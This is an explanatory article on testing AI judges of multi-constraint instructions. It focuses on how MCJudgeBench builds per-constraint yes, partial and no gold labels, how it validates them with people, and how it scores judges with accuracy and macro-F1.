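# Per-Constraint Gold Labels and Human Validation for Testing AI Judges of Complex Instructions

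## Testing an AI judge one constraint at a time

A large language model is a program that writes text, called the *response*, in reply to a written instruction. Many instructions contain several demands. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a news story in three bullet points, under 100 words and in a formal tone. Each demand that a reader can check separately is a *constraint*, and an instruction with several constraints is a multi-constraint instruction. Researchers also call a constraint a criterion, a requirement or a rubric.

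Researchers increasingly use a second language model, the *judge*, to check whether a response meets each constraint. Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them against human decisions. The human-approved answer for one constraint and one response is the *gold label*, and a judge's verdict counts as correct when it matches that label.

### Two sentences without the letter "e"

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items, for judges of multi-constraint instructions. In one example short enough to check by eye, the instruction requires two grammatical sentences that contain only valid words and never use the letter "e". A model wrote, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree."

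| Constraint | Gold label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two sentences | yes | The response has two |
| No letter "e" | no | "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain it |
| Correct grammar and valid words | yes | Both sentences are sound English |

The first sentence contains no e's, but the second contains four in three words. MCJudgeBench has a third label, *partial*, for a constraint that a response meets only in part. The label here is still *no*, because the ban covers the whole text.

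Suppose a rater gives this response a single mark. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical five-point scale, on which a 4 goes to a response that is mostly accurate but may contain slight errors. The fox response could fairly get a 4, but so could a response with three sentences and no "e", or one with two e-free sentences and a grammatical slip. Someone who saw only the 4 couldn't tell which demand the model had failed.

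Counting the constraints a response met is of limited use because the count doesn't show which ones it missed. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark of 1,000 instructions, illustrates this with a request for facts about two language models that has one primary constraint and three secondary ones. Two of the sample responses each meet three of the four constraints, so both score 0.75, and both score zero on the stricter measure, which requires a response to meet every constraint. But one misses only a secondary constraint, while the other misses the primary one. *CFBench* therefore adds a third measure, which requires a separate verdict on each constraint. It gives half the weight to the primary constraints and passes a response that scores above 0.8. The first response gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83, and passes. The second gets 0.5 and fails.

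### What code can check and what needs a reader

A short program can check whether a response meets some constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from constraints of this kind. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 kinds of constraint, including word counts, sentence counts, a ban on commas and the number of times a given letter appears. A program could also check the ban on "e" in the fox example, but not a demand for a "funny tone", because no one has a clear standard for it that a programmer could write down.

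Even the programs can misjudge a response. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set postscript. If the model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact text match, and a simple program wrongly fails the response. They added a looser check that strips out such marks and tries the response without its first or last line. This check passes some correct responses that the simple program fails, but it can also pass one that exceeds its word limit, because it has deleted a line. They therefore report scores from both checks.

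A person or an AI judge has to assess grammar, tone, and whether a summary captures the main points. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their lower cost. By Qin and colleagues' figures, three experts cost $1,416 and took 24 hours to assess five models' responses to 50 instructions. The language model GPT-4 did the same work for $19.40 in one hour.

Many recent benchmarks divide the work this way. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests systems where people and AI agents work together, uses judges only for results that a program cannot compute directly from the record of the task. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses a judge for constraints about meaning and for business or legal constraints.

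### How one score became a list of questions

InFoBench, from January 2024, did much to establish the practice of splitting instructions up. Qin and colleagues broke its 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which became eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. If a single review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is no, and InFoBench has no label for partial compliance.

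The score is the share of all questions with the answer yes, which Qin and colleagues call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

DRFR = (questions answered yes, across all instructions) ÷ (all questions, across all instructions)

The formula pools the questions from all instructions, so an instruction with eight questions counts more than one with three. CFBench calculates the share within each instruction and then averages those shares, so every instruction counts equally.

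Qin and colleagues tested whether splitting made people more consistent. They had three experts rate responses to 50 instructions, first on the five-point scale and then with the yes/no questions, and turned both sets of ratings into verdicts on which of two models had done better. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, rose from 0.28 to 0.53. The order of work may account for some of this large gain. The experts always used the five-point scale first, so that the detailed questions wouldn't influence those ratings, and had therefore already read every response when they reached the questions.

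In the same study, GPT-4 answered the questions in sequence and matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. Qin and colleagues then used GPT-4 to score the whole benchmark.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, also 2024) presents ComplexBench, which has 5,306 yes/no questions for 1,150 instructions. If a rule can decide a question, a language model extracts the relevant passage from the response and code applies the rule to it. The model answers the remaining questions itself.

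They tested this arrangement against human answers on 200 instructions. On the questions that a rule could decide, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82% of the time, and adding the rules raised this to 95%. But only 17% of the questions were of this kind, so overall agreement rose only from 85.6% to 87.8%. The remaining questions were open-ended and still depended on GPT-4 alone, which agreed with people on 86% of them.

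ComplexBench also makes some questions depend on others. One instruction asks for a description of the *Mona Lisa* and sets different requirements depending on whether the painting shows an animal. A response that follows the wrong branch gets a no for that choice and an automatic no for every question that depends on it. MCJudgeBench takes its instructions and constraints from InFoBench and ComplexBench but treats each constraint independently, so failing one never determines the label of another.

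### From the model that writes to the model that checks

InFoBench, ComplexBench and CFBench all use a judge to measure the model that wrote the response, and usually the only evidence that the judge worked was a single agreement figure on a sample. The judge's accuracy matters more now than it did in 2024. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that developers use verdicts on single criteria both to score benchmarks and as rewards in training. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong verdict on one constraint can therefore affect the total score and whatever the developer uses that score for.

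Small errors add up quickly when a response has to pass every check. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows that if each of ten checks wrongly fails only 5% of correct outputs, and the errors are independent, about 60% of correct outputs (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. Independence is a strong assumption, but in the study's data, across 12 versions of a checklist, the same multiplication came within two percentage points of the observed pass rate.

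A test of the judge keeps the response fixed and compares the judge's labels with the gold labels. Lee and colleagues score the judge with a ratio of the same form as DRFR, but it counts the constraints on which the judge's label matches the gold label. In the fox example, the writer met two of the three constraints and scores 0.67, while a judge that answers yes, no, yes matches every gold label and scores 1. A judge that answers yes three times also scores 0.67, because it missed the four e's in the response.

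Using a second judge as the standard would be cheaper than using people, but two judges can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language-model judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Where Jev was confidently wrong by the human labels, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. An outside standard is therefore needed to tell whether two judges agree because both are right or because both are wrong.

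### Scoring a judge on ten constraints

The simplest score for a judge is accuracy, the share of its labels that match the gold labels. The invented example below, with ten constraints, shows why researchers want more than accuracy. In this table, called a *confusion matrix*, each row is a gold label, each column is a label the judge gave, and each cell is the number of constraints with that pair of labels. The judge's correct labels are on the diagonal.

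| Gold label | Judge: yes | Judge: partial | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| partial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The judge got 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 right, for an accuracy of 0.7. The matrix also shows that the judge marked down two constraints the response had met and passed one the response had violated.

Two quantities describe its performance on any one label. *Precision* is the share of the judge's uses of a label that were correct: the judge said yes six times and was right five times, so its precision on yes is 5/6. *Recall* is the share of the constraints with that gold label that the judge found. Seven constraints had the gold label yes and the judge found five, so its recall is 5/7. A judge can raise either one at the expense of the other, for instance by saying no only when the violation is blatant. The *F1 score*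 combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a label with one constraint counts as much as a label with seven.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.77 |
| partial | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
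| Macro-F1 | | | 0.65 |

A judge that answers yes every time matches the seven gold yes labels, so its accuracy is also 0.7. Its F1 on yes is even higher, at 0.82. But it never answers partial or no, so its F1 on both is zero (by convention, where the formula would divide by zero) and its macro-F1 falls to 0.27.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that people use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the labels first and then combines the two averages, which gives 0.67 in this example. The difference is small here, but with three labels it can reach 0.44, and it can change which of two systems ranks higher. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula, because the second can give too high a score to a system whose errors are heavily skewed in one direction.

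A judge that always answers yes is a useful baseline for real data, where most constraints are met. Of the 653 gold labels in MCJudgeBench, 555 are yes, 65 are no and 33 are partial, so always answering yes would give an accuracy of 0.85. Eight of the eleven judge configurations that Lee and colleagues tested scored below that. Because the labels are so imbalanced, they also report macro-F1. Always answering yes would score 0.31 on that measure, and all eleven configurations scored well above it.

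Macro-F1 is still an average, and the scores for the separate labels can be more informative. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels and reports one F1 score for constraints that a response followed and another for those it violated. The model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct scored 0.84 on the first and 0.25 on the second, while people scored 0.92 and 0.74. Since responses followed about 75% of the constraints, a judge that always answered "followed" would get roughly 0.85 on the first score, so the model's 0.84 is very weak evidence that it can judge anything, and its 0.25 is more informative.

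Some researchers report only the recall for each label, often without calling it that. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for constraints in longer conversations, tested four candidate judges before choosing one. It reports the share of correct verdicts separately for responses known to satisfy a constraint and responses known to violate it. A judge that marks every constraint as satisfied would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

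## How a yes, partial and no label set is made

Lee and colleagues published MCJudgeBench in May 2026. They kept the instructions and constraints from InFoBench and ComplexBench, but had a model write new responses and had people label each one from scratch.

Every item in the benchmark is a record with five parts:

x = (I, y, C, L, P)

I is the instruction and y is the response. C is the list of constraints, and L is the list of gold labels, one for each constraint. P is a set of rewrites of the response that should get the same labels.

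For the fox response, C contains the constraints on sentence count, the letter "e" and grammar, and L is (yes, no, yes). P contains two rewrites, one that changes the first sentence to "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond" and one that swaps the two sentences. A judge receives I, y and C and must reproduce L.

### From 1,650 source instructions to 141

MCJudgeBench takes its easy and hard parts from InFoBench's 500 instructions and its complex part from ComplexBench's 1,150. Lee and colleagues first removed items with missing content, as well as items with Chinese-language material because they wanted a benchmark in English. The language filter matters mostly for ComplexBench, which Wen and colleagues built in Chinese. They translated it with the language model GLM-4 and corrected the translation by hand.

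A second filter used the source benchmarks' task categories to remove kinds of task that tend to depend on culturally specific personas or on background knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. Lee and colleagues don't name the removed categories. In ComplexBench, the best candidates are probably role play (95 instructions) and advanced Chinese understanding (62).

The finished benchmark has 48 of InFoBench's 252 easy instructions, 52 of its 248 hard ones and 41 of ComplexBench's 1,150. That is about one in five from InFoBench and one in 28 from ComplexBench. The two categories likely to have been filtered out account for only 157 of the ComplexBench instructions, so something else removed most of the rest. Lee and colleagues don't report how many items each filter removed or whether they sampled from what was left, so it is hard to tell how well the 41 represent ComplexBench. The 41 do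 have a similar number of constraints, averaging 4.5 each compared with 4.6 across ComplexBench.

### Why a small model wrote the responses

Lee and colleagues generated one response to each instruction with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available model that is small by current standards, with four billion parameters. The prompt only asked the model to answer the instruction and output nothing else.

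They chose a small model because stronger ones more often meet every constraint. A response that meets every constraint gets only yes labels, so it tells us little about whether a judge is better than one that always answers yes. They wanted natural mistakes, including partial ones, but they don't report testing a stronger model to see how much the choice mattered.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a harder set of instructions, with 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. The best model met every criterion on 40% of the prompts. If each criterion had the same independent chance of being met, this result would mean that the model met about 96% of the criteria (0.957²¹ ≈ 0.40). The true figure would be lower if failures cluster in the same responses, but most of the labels would almost certainly still be yes.

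Mehta and colleagues also tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on similar prompts. Before they trained it on such tasks, the share of criteria it met was roughly 16 percentage points lower than for a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger. A weaker model therefore supplies more failures, but harder instructions do too, and they can make even strong models fail.

The source of the failures matters if a developer wants to use the judge on strong models. Wen and colleagues found with IF-RewardBench that judges do worse as responses get better. A judge's score on Qwen's responses may therefore overstate how well it would check responses from a frontier model.

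### The labelling rules

The label *yes* means that the response clearly meets the constraint. *No* means that it clearly violates the constraint or leaves out what the constraint asks for. *Partial* means that it meets only part of the constraint.

Both source benchmarks would count a partial as a no. Wen and colleagues instructed ComplexBench's annotators not to accept "basically correct" as a reason for a yes, and to answer no when they couldn't tell. MCJudgeBench's third label separates near misses from outright failures. Unlike ComplexBench, MCJudgeBench has no default label for doubtful cases. Each of its three label definitions requires something to be clear, so no label is meant for cases an annotator finds unclear.

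Lee and colleagues gave their annotators five rules. The first was to label every constraint separately. Otherwise, an obvious failure could lower an annotator's opinion of the whole response and make them label the other constraints too harshly. For example, the fox response breaks the ban on "e", but its grammar is sound, so it gets a yes for grammar.

The annotators also had to rely only on the instruction, the response and the text of the constraint. Two people with different ideas about what the user probably wanted can label the same response differently, and nobody reading the record later could tell why.

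A related rule told them not to assume information missing from the response. One instruction in the benchmark is to give the age rating of a violent video game, followed by an explanation of at most 50 characters with no emotional attitude. Qwen answered only "R-rated". The rating is correct, and a reader could easily guess the explanation, but the response doesn't contain one. The three constraints on the explanation (that it exists, is short enough and is unemotional) are therefore all labeled no.

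Annotators gave no credit for fluent writing when a response failed a constraint. Language models write fluently even when they ignore part of an instruction, so an annotator who rewards good prose would miss some of the failures the benchmark needs.

The last rule allowed annotators to choose "partial" only when they had clear evidence that the response met part of the constraint. Without this rule, they might choose it whenever they were unsure, and the label would then reflect their doubt instead of how well the response met the constraint.

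The AI judges get nearly the same rules in their prompt, in places word for word. The prompt also tells the judge to be a strict evaluator and to return its labels in a fixed format. Sharing the rules makes the comparison fairer, because a judge can't disagree with the gold label merely because it was given a different definition of partial. People and models may still read the same rule differently.

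### Eight types of constraint

Lee and colleagues also sorted the constraints by what someone has to do to check them. InFoBench has one broad type for content, while MCJudgeBench has several and separates claims that a reader can check against text in the prompt from those that require outside knowledge.

| Type | What has to be checked | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Whether particular information or sections are present | 190 |
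| Content | Whether the response is the right kind of text, such as a report or a tutorial | 118 |
| Factuality/Rationality | Whether claims are true or plausible, given knowledge from outside the prompt | 99 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the response agrees with material in the prompt | 88 |
| Numeric | Counts and limits, such as the number of words or items | 76 |
| Format | Layout, such as a table, headings or a fixed template | 70 |
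| Style | Tone, register or persona | 51 |
| Lexicon | Whether particular words, phrases or symbols appear | 25 |

The language model GPT-5 mini read the text of each constraint and proposed one type. People then reviewed and corrected the proposals, and added types to constraints that needed more than one kind of check, such as a constraint that requires certain content in a certain layout. The counts for all types add up to 717, which is 64 more than the 653 constraints. Since 64 constraints have more than one type, each of those must have exactly two.

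Lee and colleagues don't say how many proposals the annotators changed. Annotators may accept a plausible proposal too readily, so some of the types could reflect GPT-5 mini's output more than a person's judgment. This would affect comparisons between types but not a judge's overall score, which depends only on the yes, partial and no labels. Lee and colleagues report that people assigned those labels without machine proposals.

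A program could often check Numeric, Format and Lexicon constraints, but these make up only 24% of the type labels.

The Factuality/Rationality type also fits awkwardly with the rule about using only the three texts. Annotators need outside knowledge to decide whether a claim about the world is true, and the type's definition explicitly allows for it. They presumably used what they already knew. It is unclear whether they could also look things up, which could change some labels. The experts who labelled InFoBench responses for Qin and colleagues did use online research tools.

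### Rewrites that keep the labels

A good judge should give the same verdicts when a response changes in ways that don't matter. To test whether judges do this, Lee and colleagues needed altered responses whose correct labels they already knew. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite each of the 141 responses in two ways, for 282 rewrites in total.

There are two kinds of change. A *local paraphrase* changes wording within a phrase or sentence, as when "a still pond" becomes "a tranquil pond". A *structural reorganization* rearranges the text, for example by reordering independent sentences or regrouping them into different paragraphs. Lee and colleagues ruled out adding text, cutting text or changing the style, because these larger changes could easily alter whether a response meets a constraint on length, content or tone.

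The prompt gave GPT-5 mini the instruction, the response and the constraints grouped by gold label. When rewriting the response, the model had to keep every satisfied constraint satisfied, leave violations in place and not complete anything that was only partly done, even though language models usually tend to improve a text. If it found no safe way to rewrite the response, it could decline.

People then checked each rewrite and kept it only if every label stayed the same. They kept 201 rewrites (71%), of which 107 were paraphrases and 94 were reorganizations. The proportion was 71% or 72% for each of the easy, hard and complex instructions.

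Most of the 81 exclusions came from responses that left almost no room for change. The one-word answer "R-rated" has no other wording that satisfies the instruction. In another case, Qwen had drawn an apartment floor plan with underscores and vertical bars, and any meaningful change risked moving a wall or a label. The remaining rewrites therefore probably include a smaller share of tightly formatted responses than the benchmark does, so the test could miss a judge's instability on such responses.

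A paraphrase can change how badly a response fails without changing its gold label. The first sentence of the original fox response has no "e", but the paraphrase adds one with "shimmers", which raises the response's total from four to five. The gold label is "no" for both versions, but the paraphrase may be slightly easier for a judge that misses some violations, because both of its sentences break the rule.

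### 555 yes, 65 no and 33 partial

The finished label set is very uneven.

| Part | Instructions | Constraints | yes | partial | no | Share not yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 | 131 | 120 | 5 | 6 | 8% |
| Hard | 52 | 336 | 293 | 12 | 31 | 13% |
| Complex | 41 | 186 | 142 | 16 | 28 | 24% |
| Total | 141 | 653 | 555 | 33 | 65 | 15% |

The complex instructions contribute only 28% of the constraints but almost half of the partial labels. They average fewer constraints than the hard instructions (4.5 against 6.5), so the number of constraints per instruction doesn't explain this. But they are much longer, averaging 228 words against 60. Many instructions in ComplexBench also set tasks that depend on each other or on a condition, which gives the model more ways to make mistakes.

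There are 98 partial or no labels for 141 responses, so at least 43 responses must meet all their constraints. Qwen is small, but it isn't especially bad at following these instructions. In early 2024 Qin and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 met 90% of the easy constraints in InFoBench and 89% of the hard ones. The weakest of their six models, Vicuna-13B, met 86% and 75%. Qwen's figures in MCJudgeBench are 92% and 87%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 did the scoring in the earlier study and Lee and colleagues used only part of InFoBench. Even so, Qwen, which they picked for its mistakes, seems to perform about as well as the leading model of two years earlier. A researcher who wants the same mix of labels will probably need harder instructions, a weaker model or both.

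The small number of failures limits how precisely the benchmark can measure judges. With only 33 partial labels, each one accounts for three percentage points of a judge's recall on partial. If a judge finds about half of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 17 points either way, even if the labels are independent. They aren't entirely independent, since the missing explanation of the game rating alone produced three of the 65 no labels. At the present rate, collecting 100 partial labels would take about 2,000 constraints, or some 430 instructions.

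IF-RewardBench has a more even mix, with about 75% of constraints followed. Its responses come from 16 models of varying ability, which probably explains some of the ten-point difference from MCJudgeBench, but the way Wen and colleagues selected responses also contributes. For each instruction, they had one model write eight responses and kept a response only if they could rank it against another, meaning that one of the two did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Eight flawless responses can't be ranked this way, so this removed any instruction that a model handled perfectly every time.

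Researchers can also fix the mix of compliant and violating answers in advance. For *SEQUOR*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote some answers to satisfy a constraint and others to violate it. This supplies as many violations as a researcher wants, even from strong models. But a violation that a model writes on request may be more blatant than one it makes when asked to comply, so a judge that catches the first kind could still miss the second. A set with only answers written to satisfy or violate a constraint also has no examples of partial compliance, where natural mistakes are most useful.

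### Gaps in the account of the labelling

Lee and colleagues describe the labelling rules and the order of work in detail, but say much less about the annotators. Three annotators independently labelled a shared 10% of the instructions, about 14, and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.88). For the other 127 or so, Lee and colleagues say only that human annotators assigned the labels. They don't say whether one person or several labelled each response, whether the same three people did all the work, or what experience the annotators had.

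They also don't explain how they settled disagreements. The three annotators didn't always agree on the shared part, yet each constraint has a single gold label. A majority vote, a discussion and a senior annotator's decision could each produce a different label, especially where one person chose yes, another partial and the third no.

In the final stage of human validation, annotators reviewed the constraint types and checked the rewrites against the existing labels. Checking a rewrite might lead someone to notice a wrong label on the original, but Lee and colleagues don't mention a systematic second review of the yes, partial and no labels. Outside the shared part, a gold label may therefore be one person's unchecked decision.

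Lee and colleagues' published criteria contain definitions and rules but no worked examples of a partial, and they mention no training. For ComplexBench, Wen and colleagues gave annotators a tutorial of 50 samples with feedback, and included examples in the guidelines for checking responses. They also spot-checked the work and retrained annotators on the problems they found. Lee and colleagues may have done something similar without reporting it. If they didn't, their annotators had to decide for themselves how much of a constraint a response must meet to earn a partial. The two source benchmarks offered no precedent, because neither has that label.

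## Borderline cases and the rules that decide them

Annotators hesitate over a constraint for at least three reasons, and if a middle label is available, they are tempted to write "partial" whatever the reason. Suppose an instruction asks for the names of three rivers in Portugal.

One response names only two. It has met part of the constraint, so partial describes it accurately.

Another names the Mondego, the Sado and the Paiva, and the annotator has never heard of the Paiva. It is a Portuguese river, so the right label is yes. The annotator is in doubt because they don't know the river, and a quick search would resolve that.

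A third response names the Tagus, the Douro and the Guadiana, which all flow through Portugal but rise in Spain. The correct label is either yes or no, not partial, depending on what "in Portugal" means. It is yes if the phrase covers any river that crosses the country, and no if it covers only rivers that lie wholly inside it, because the response names none of those.

When a response meets a constraint only to some degree, annotators need a partial label and a guideline that defines how much is enough. When they are unsure, they need to be able to search, count or ask a colleague, and to flag any doubt that remains. If a constraint's wording is ambiguous, whoever runs the project should settle it once, because every response to the instruction will raise the same question. Sometimes two readings of a constraint are both sound, and a single gold label can't record the answer.

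MCJudgeBench uses the label partial only for degree and gives annotators no way to record the other two. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that partial can be hard to tell from yes or no, and that some constraints allow several reasonable interpretations. Many projects avoid the middle label by labeling every doubtful case no. In the prompt for a yes/no judge in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), for example, partial satisfaction, satisfaction that rests on inference, and uncertainty all count as no. This rule is simple and consistent, but nobody can later tell which no labels mean "half done" and which mean "couldn't tell".

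Yes/no labels don't record how badly a response fails a constraint, which can make rankings based on them ambiguous. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues ranked pairs of responses by their yes/no labels, then asked annotators to remove ambiguous pairs, including those where both responses broke a constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. Pan and colleagues trace borderline cases to ambiguity in either the response or the constraint, and they discard items that stay in dispute. Removing such cases makes the labels cleaner, but a judge's score on the remaining items is weak evidence of how the judge handles hard cases.

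### Where partial begins and ends

*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts constraints into binary and continuous before scoring them. A binary constraint, such as one on exact formatting, can score only 0 or 1, while a continuous one, such as one on the level of detail, can score anything from 0 to 1. The same sorting would help human annotators, who could then use the label "partial" only for continuous constraints.

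When a constraint can be met by degrees, raters can easily disagree about where "partial" ends and "no" begins. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether models keep to a research brief while a user pushes them to improve a proposal. Human raters and an AI judge each marked the brief's constraints as satisfied, stretched or violated. Of the 486 items that both labelled, the human raters marked 27 as violated and 34 as stretched, while the judge marked none as violated and 26 as stretched.

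Kruthof also had judges score each whole proposal from 0 to 4, where 3 meant that it stretched a constraint. The main judge gave a 3 to 91% of the proposals that departed from constraints the model could still recite. With a more sceptical prompt, on runs from five of the seven models, 87% of such proposals scored below 3. Judges found a problem under both prompts but rated its severity differently. Human annotators with only a one-line definition of "partial" may well disagree in the same way, so a guideline should include examples from both sides of the boundary.

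### Several demands in one constraint

One MCJudgeBench instruction is to draw an apartment floor plan in text. Four of its five constraints each check one thing: that the text is a floor plan, that it uses the right symbols for walls, that labels show what the rooms are for, and that the outer walls enclose the rest. The fifth checks whether the drawing shows a two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment with a living room and a kitchen, and Lee and colleagues gave it a gold label of "no".

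That label is debatable. The constraint on room labels got a yes, so the drawing names at least some rooms, presumably including some the user asked for. This looks like a partial under the benchmark's own definition. Someone could defend the no by arguing that the constraint describes one kind of apartment, and that an apartment with a single bathroom isn't of that kind. Lee and colleagues don't explain which view their annotators took. Without a rule, one annotator could count rooms while another judges the apartment as a whole, and both would be following their instructions.

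The usual remedy is to split the constraint. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms, which its guideline splits into two criteria. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has the same rule for criteria joined by "and", so that each pass or fail is unambiguous.

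The floor-plan constraint splits naturally into four: two bedrooms, two bathrooms, a living room and a kitchen. If the drawing lacked only one bathroom, three of these would get a yes and one a no, so annotators wouldn't need to label the whole set "partial". But splitting also raises the drawing's score from 0.6 (three of five constraints) to 0.75 (six of eight), because the rooms now make up half of the list. An annotator might still want to label one bathroom out of two "partial". Splitting that constraint into "a bathroom" and "a second bathroom" would settle this but give bathrooms even more weight.

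Some constraints shouldn't be split. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating criteria automatically, allows a combined criterion when its elements only make sense together. Suppose a user wants a line from *Hamlet* and the name of the character who speaks it. A response that quotes one of Hamlet's lines but credits Ophelia would pass both "quotes a line" and "names a character", although the user wanted the two to match. Splitting doesn't help with tone either, since a letter can be somewhat formal no matter how finely someone divides the rest of the instruction.

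Even a good split can leave one constraint dependent on another. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) use questions to check whether an AI-generated image matches its description. A "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong colour, so they ask first whether there is a motorcycle and then whether it is blue. If there is no motorcycle, the second question has no sensible answer, and they skip it.

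### Three no labels from one omission

The age-rating example from MCJudgeBench raises the same problem in text. The response, "R-rated", leaves out the short, unemotional explanation that the instruction required.

The table compares the gold labels with two other ways to treat the missing explanation.

| Constraint | Gold label | Limits on absent text count as met | Dependent constraints skipped |
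|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judges the content to be R-rated | yes | yes | yes |
| Responds with "R-rated" | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives an explanation | no | no | no |
| Explanation has at most 50 characters | no | yes | skipped |
| Explanation has no emotional attitude | no | yes | skipped |
| Share met | 2/5 | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The middle column is easier to defend than it may look. A missing explanation has zero characters, so it doesn't exceed the 50-character limit. Logicians treat a claim about every member of an empty set as true, so every sentence of a missing explanation is unemotional. More importantly, MCJudgeBench asks annotators to label each constraint independently, and the third constraint's label already records the omission. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes a rule that AI judges should not fail a criterion merely because another part of the task is missing.

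On the other hand, the user asked for a short explanation, not just a limit on any explanation that appeared, and didn't get one. MCJudgeBench's definition of no covers missing content, and so does the one in the judge prompt of *RubricArmor* (2026). The wording of the last constraint also favours a no, because the criterion is whether the model outputs an explanation without emotional attitude, and it outputs no explanation. The length constraint is less clear, because its wording presupposes a text whose characters can be counted.

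The gold labels seem right to me on balance, and a comparison with a slightly different response shows why.

Suppose a model writes an unemotional explanation of 60 characters, ten over the limit. The response fails only the length limit and scores 4/5. If limits on absent text counted as met, the response with no explanation would also score 4/5, so a model would lose nothing by leaving the explanation out. Under the gold labels, the response with no explanation scores 2/5.

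The label should therefore depend on whether the instruction requires the limited text. If required text is missing, the label for the limit is "no". If the instruction had said "if you add a note, keep it under 50 characters", a response with no note would comply.

Three no labels still don't amount to three separate mistakes, because the criteria overlap. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* lists this overlap as a known failure because it penalises a response twice for one fault. Credit can overlap too, since the single answer "R-rated" earns both yes labels here.

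### How dependent constraints affect a score

The age-rating item comes from ComplexBench, which has a formula for passing a no on to dependent questions. Each question q first gets its own result, r_q, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The final result is

r′_q = r_q × (the product of r_p over every question p that q depends on)

ComplexBench's published examples don't make a length question depend on whether the text it measures exists, so this formula doesn't seem to explain the three no labels. In the *Mona Lisa* item, the length question depends on no other question, even though one asks whether the description is there at all.

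A closer parallel is an item about special drawing rights, a reserve asset of the International Monetary Fund. If a country has none, the model must explain why in at most 100 characters. In the data that Wen and colleagues released, the length question depends only on whether the model judged the country correctly. A model that judges correctly but omits the explanation fails because the length question's own rule requires 1 to 100 characters, not because of a no on another question. For questions that GPT-4 answers, Wen and colleagues include a similar rule in the prompt, which says the answer is no if a question is about the second sentence and the response has only one.

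If the age-rating item follows this pattern, ComplexBench and MCJudgeBench agree on all five labels. They would differ if the model got the game's content wrong, because only ComplexBench carries that failure over to the constraints that depend on it.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of handling dependence between criteria that serve as rewards in training. It distinguishes a prerequisite, which supports the credit for another criterion, from an activation condition, which decides whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly when the response gives clinical advice.

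The GEAR method reduces a criterion's score when another criterion it depends on fails, but not always to zero. Suppose a judge gives a missing explanation a 0 and its length limit a 1. GEAR would lower the limit's score to 0.6 if the explanation were a weak prerequisite, 0.2 if it were a strong one and 0 if it were an activation condition.

They trained two models with each method and averaged the results over three benchmarks.

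| Model trained | Criteria scored independently | Failure always passed on | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Passing every failure on to dependent constraints did worse than ignoring dependence. Lv and colleagues argue that such strict rules are brittle when judges make mistakes, because one incorrect "no" can remove credit for every constraint that depends on it. These results concern rewards for training, so they don't establish which gold label is correct. They suggest that a label set should store the dependencies alongside the labels, so that each user can decide how to combine them.

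### Near misses and single exceptions

If an explanation may have at most 50 characters and has 51, an annotator could call it close enough, partial or a violation. The best label is "no", because a maximum can't be partly met. *Not All Criteria Matter* likewise warns judges that "exactly", "at least" and "at most" are not interchangeable. Annotators should also count the characters themselves, even if the response ends with a note that it has 49.

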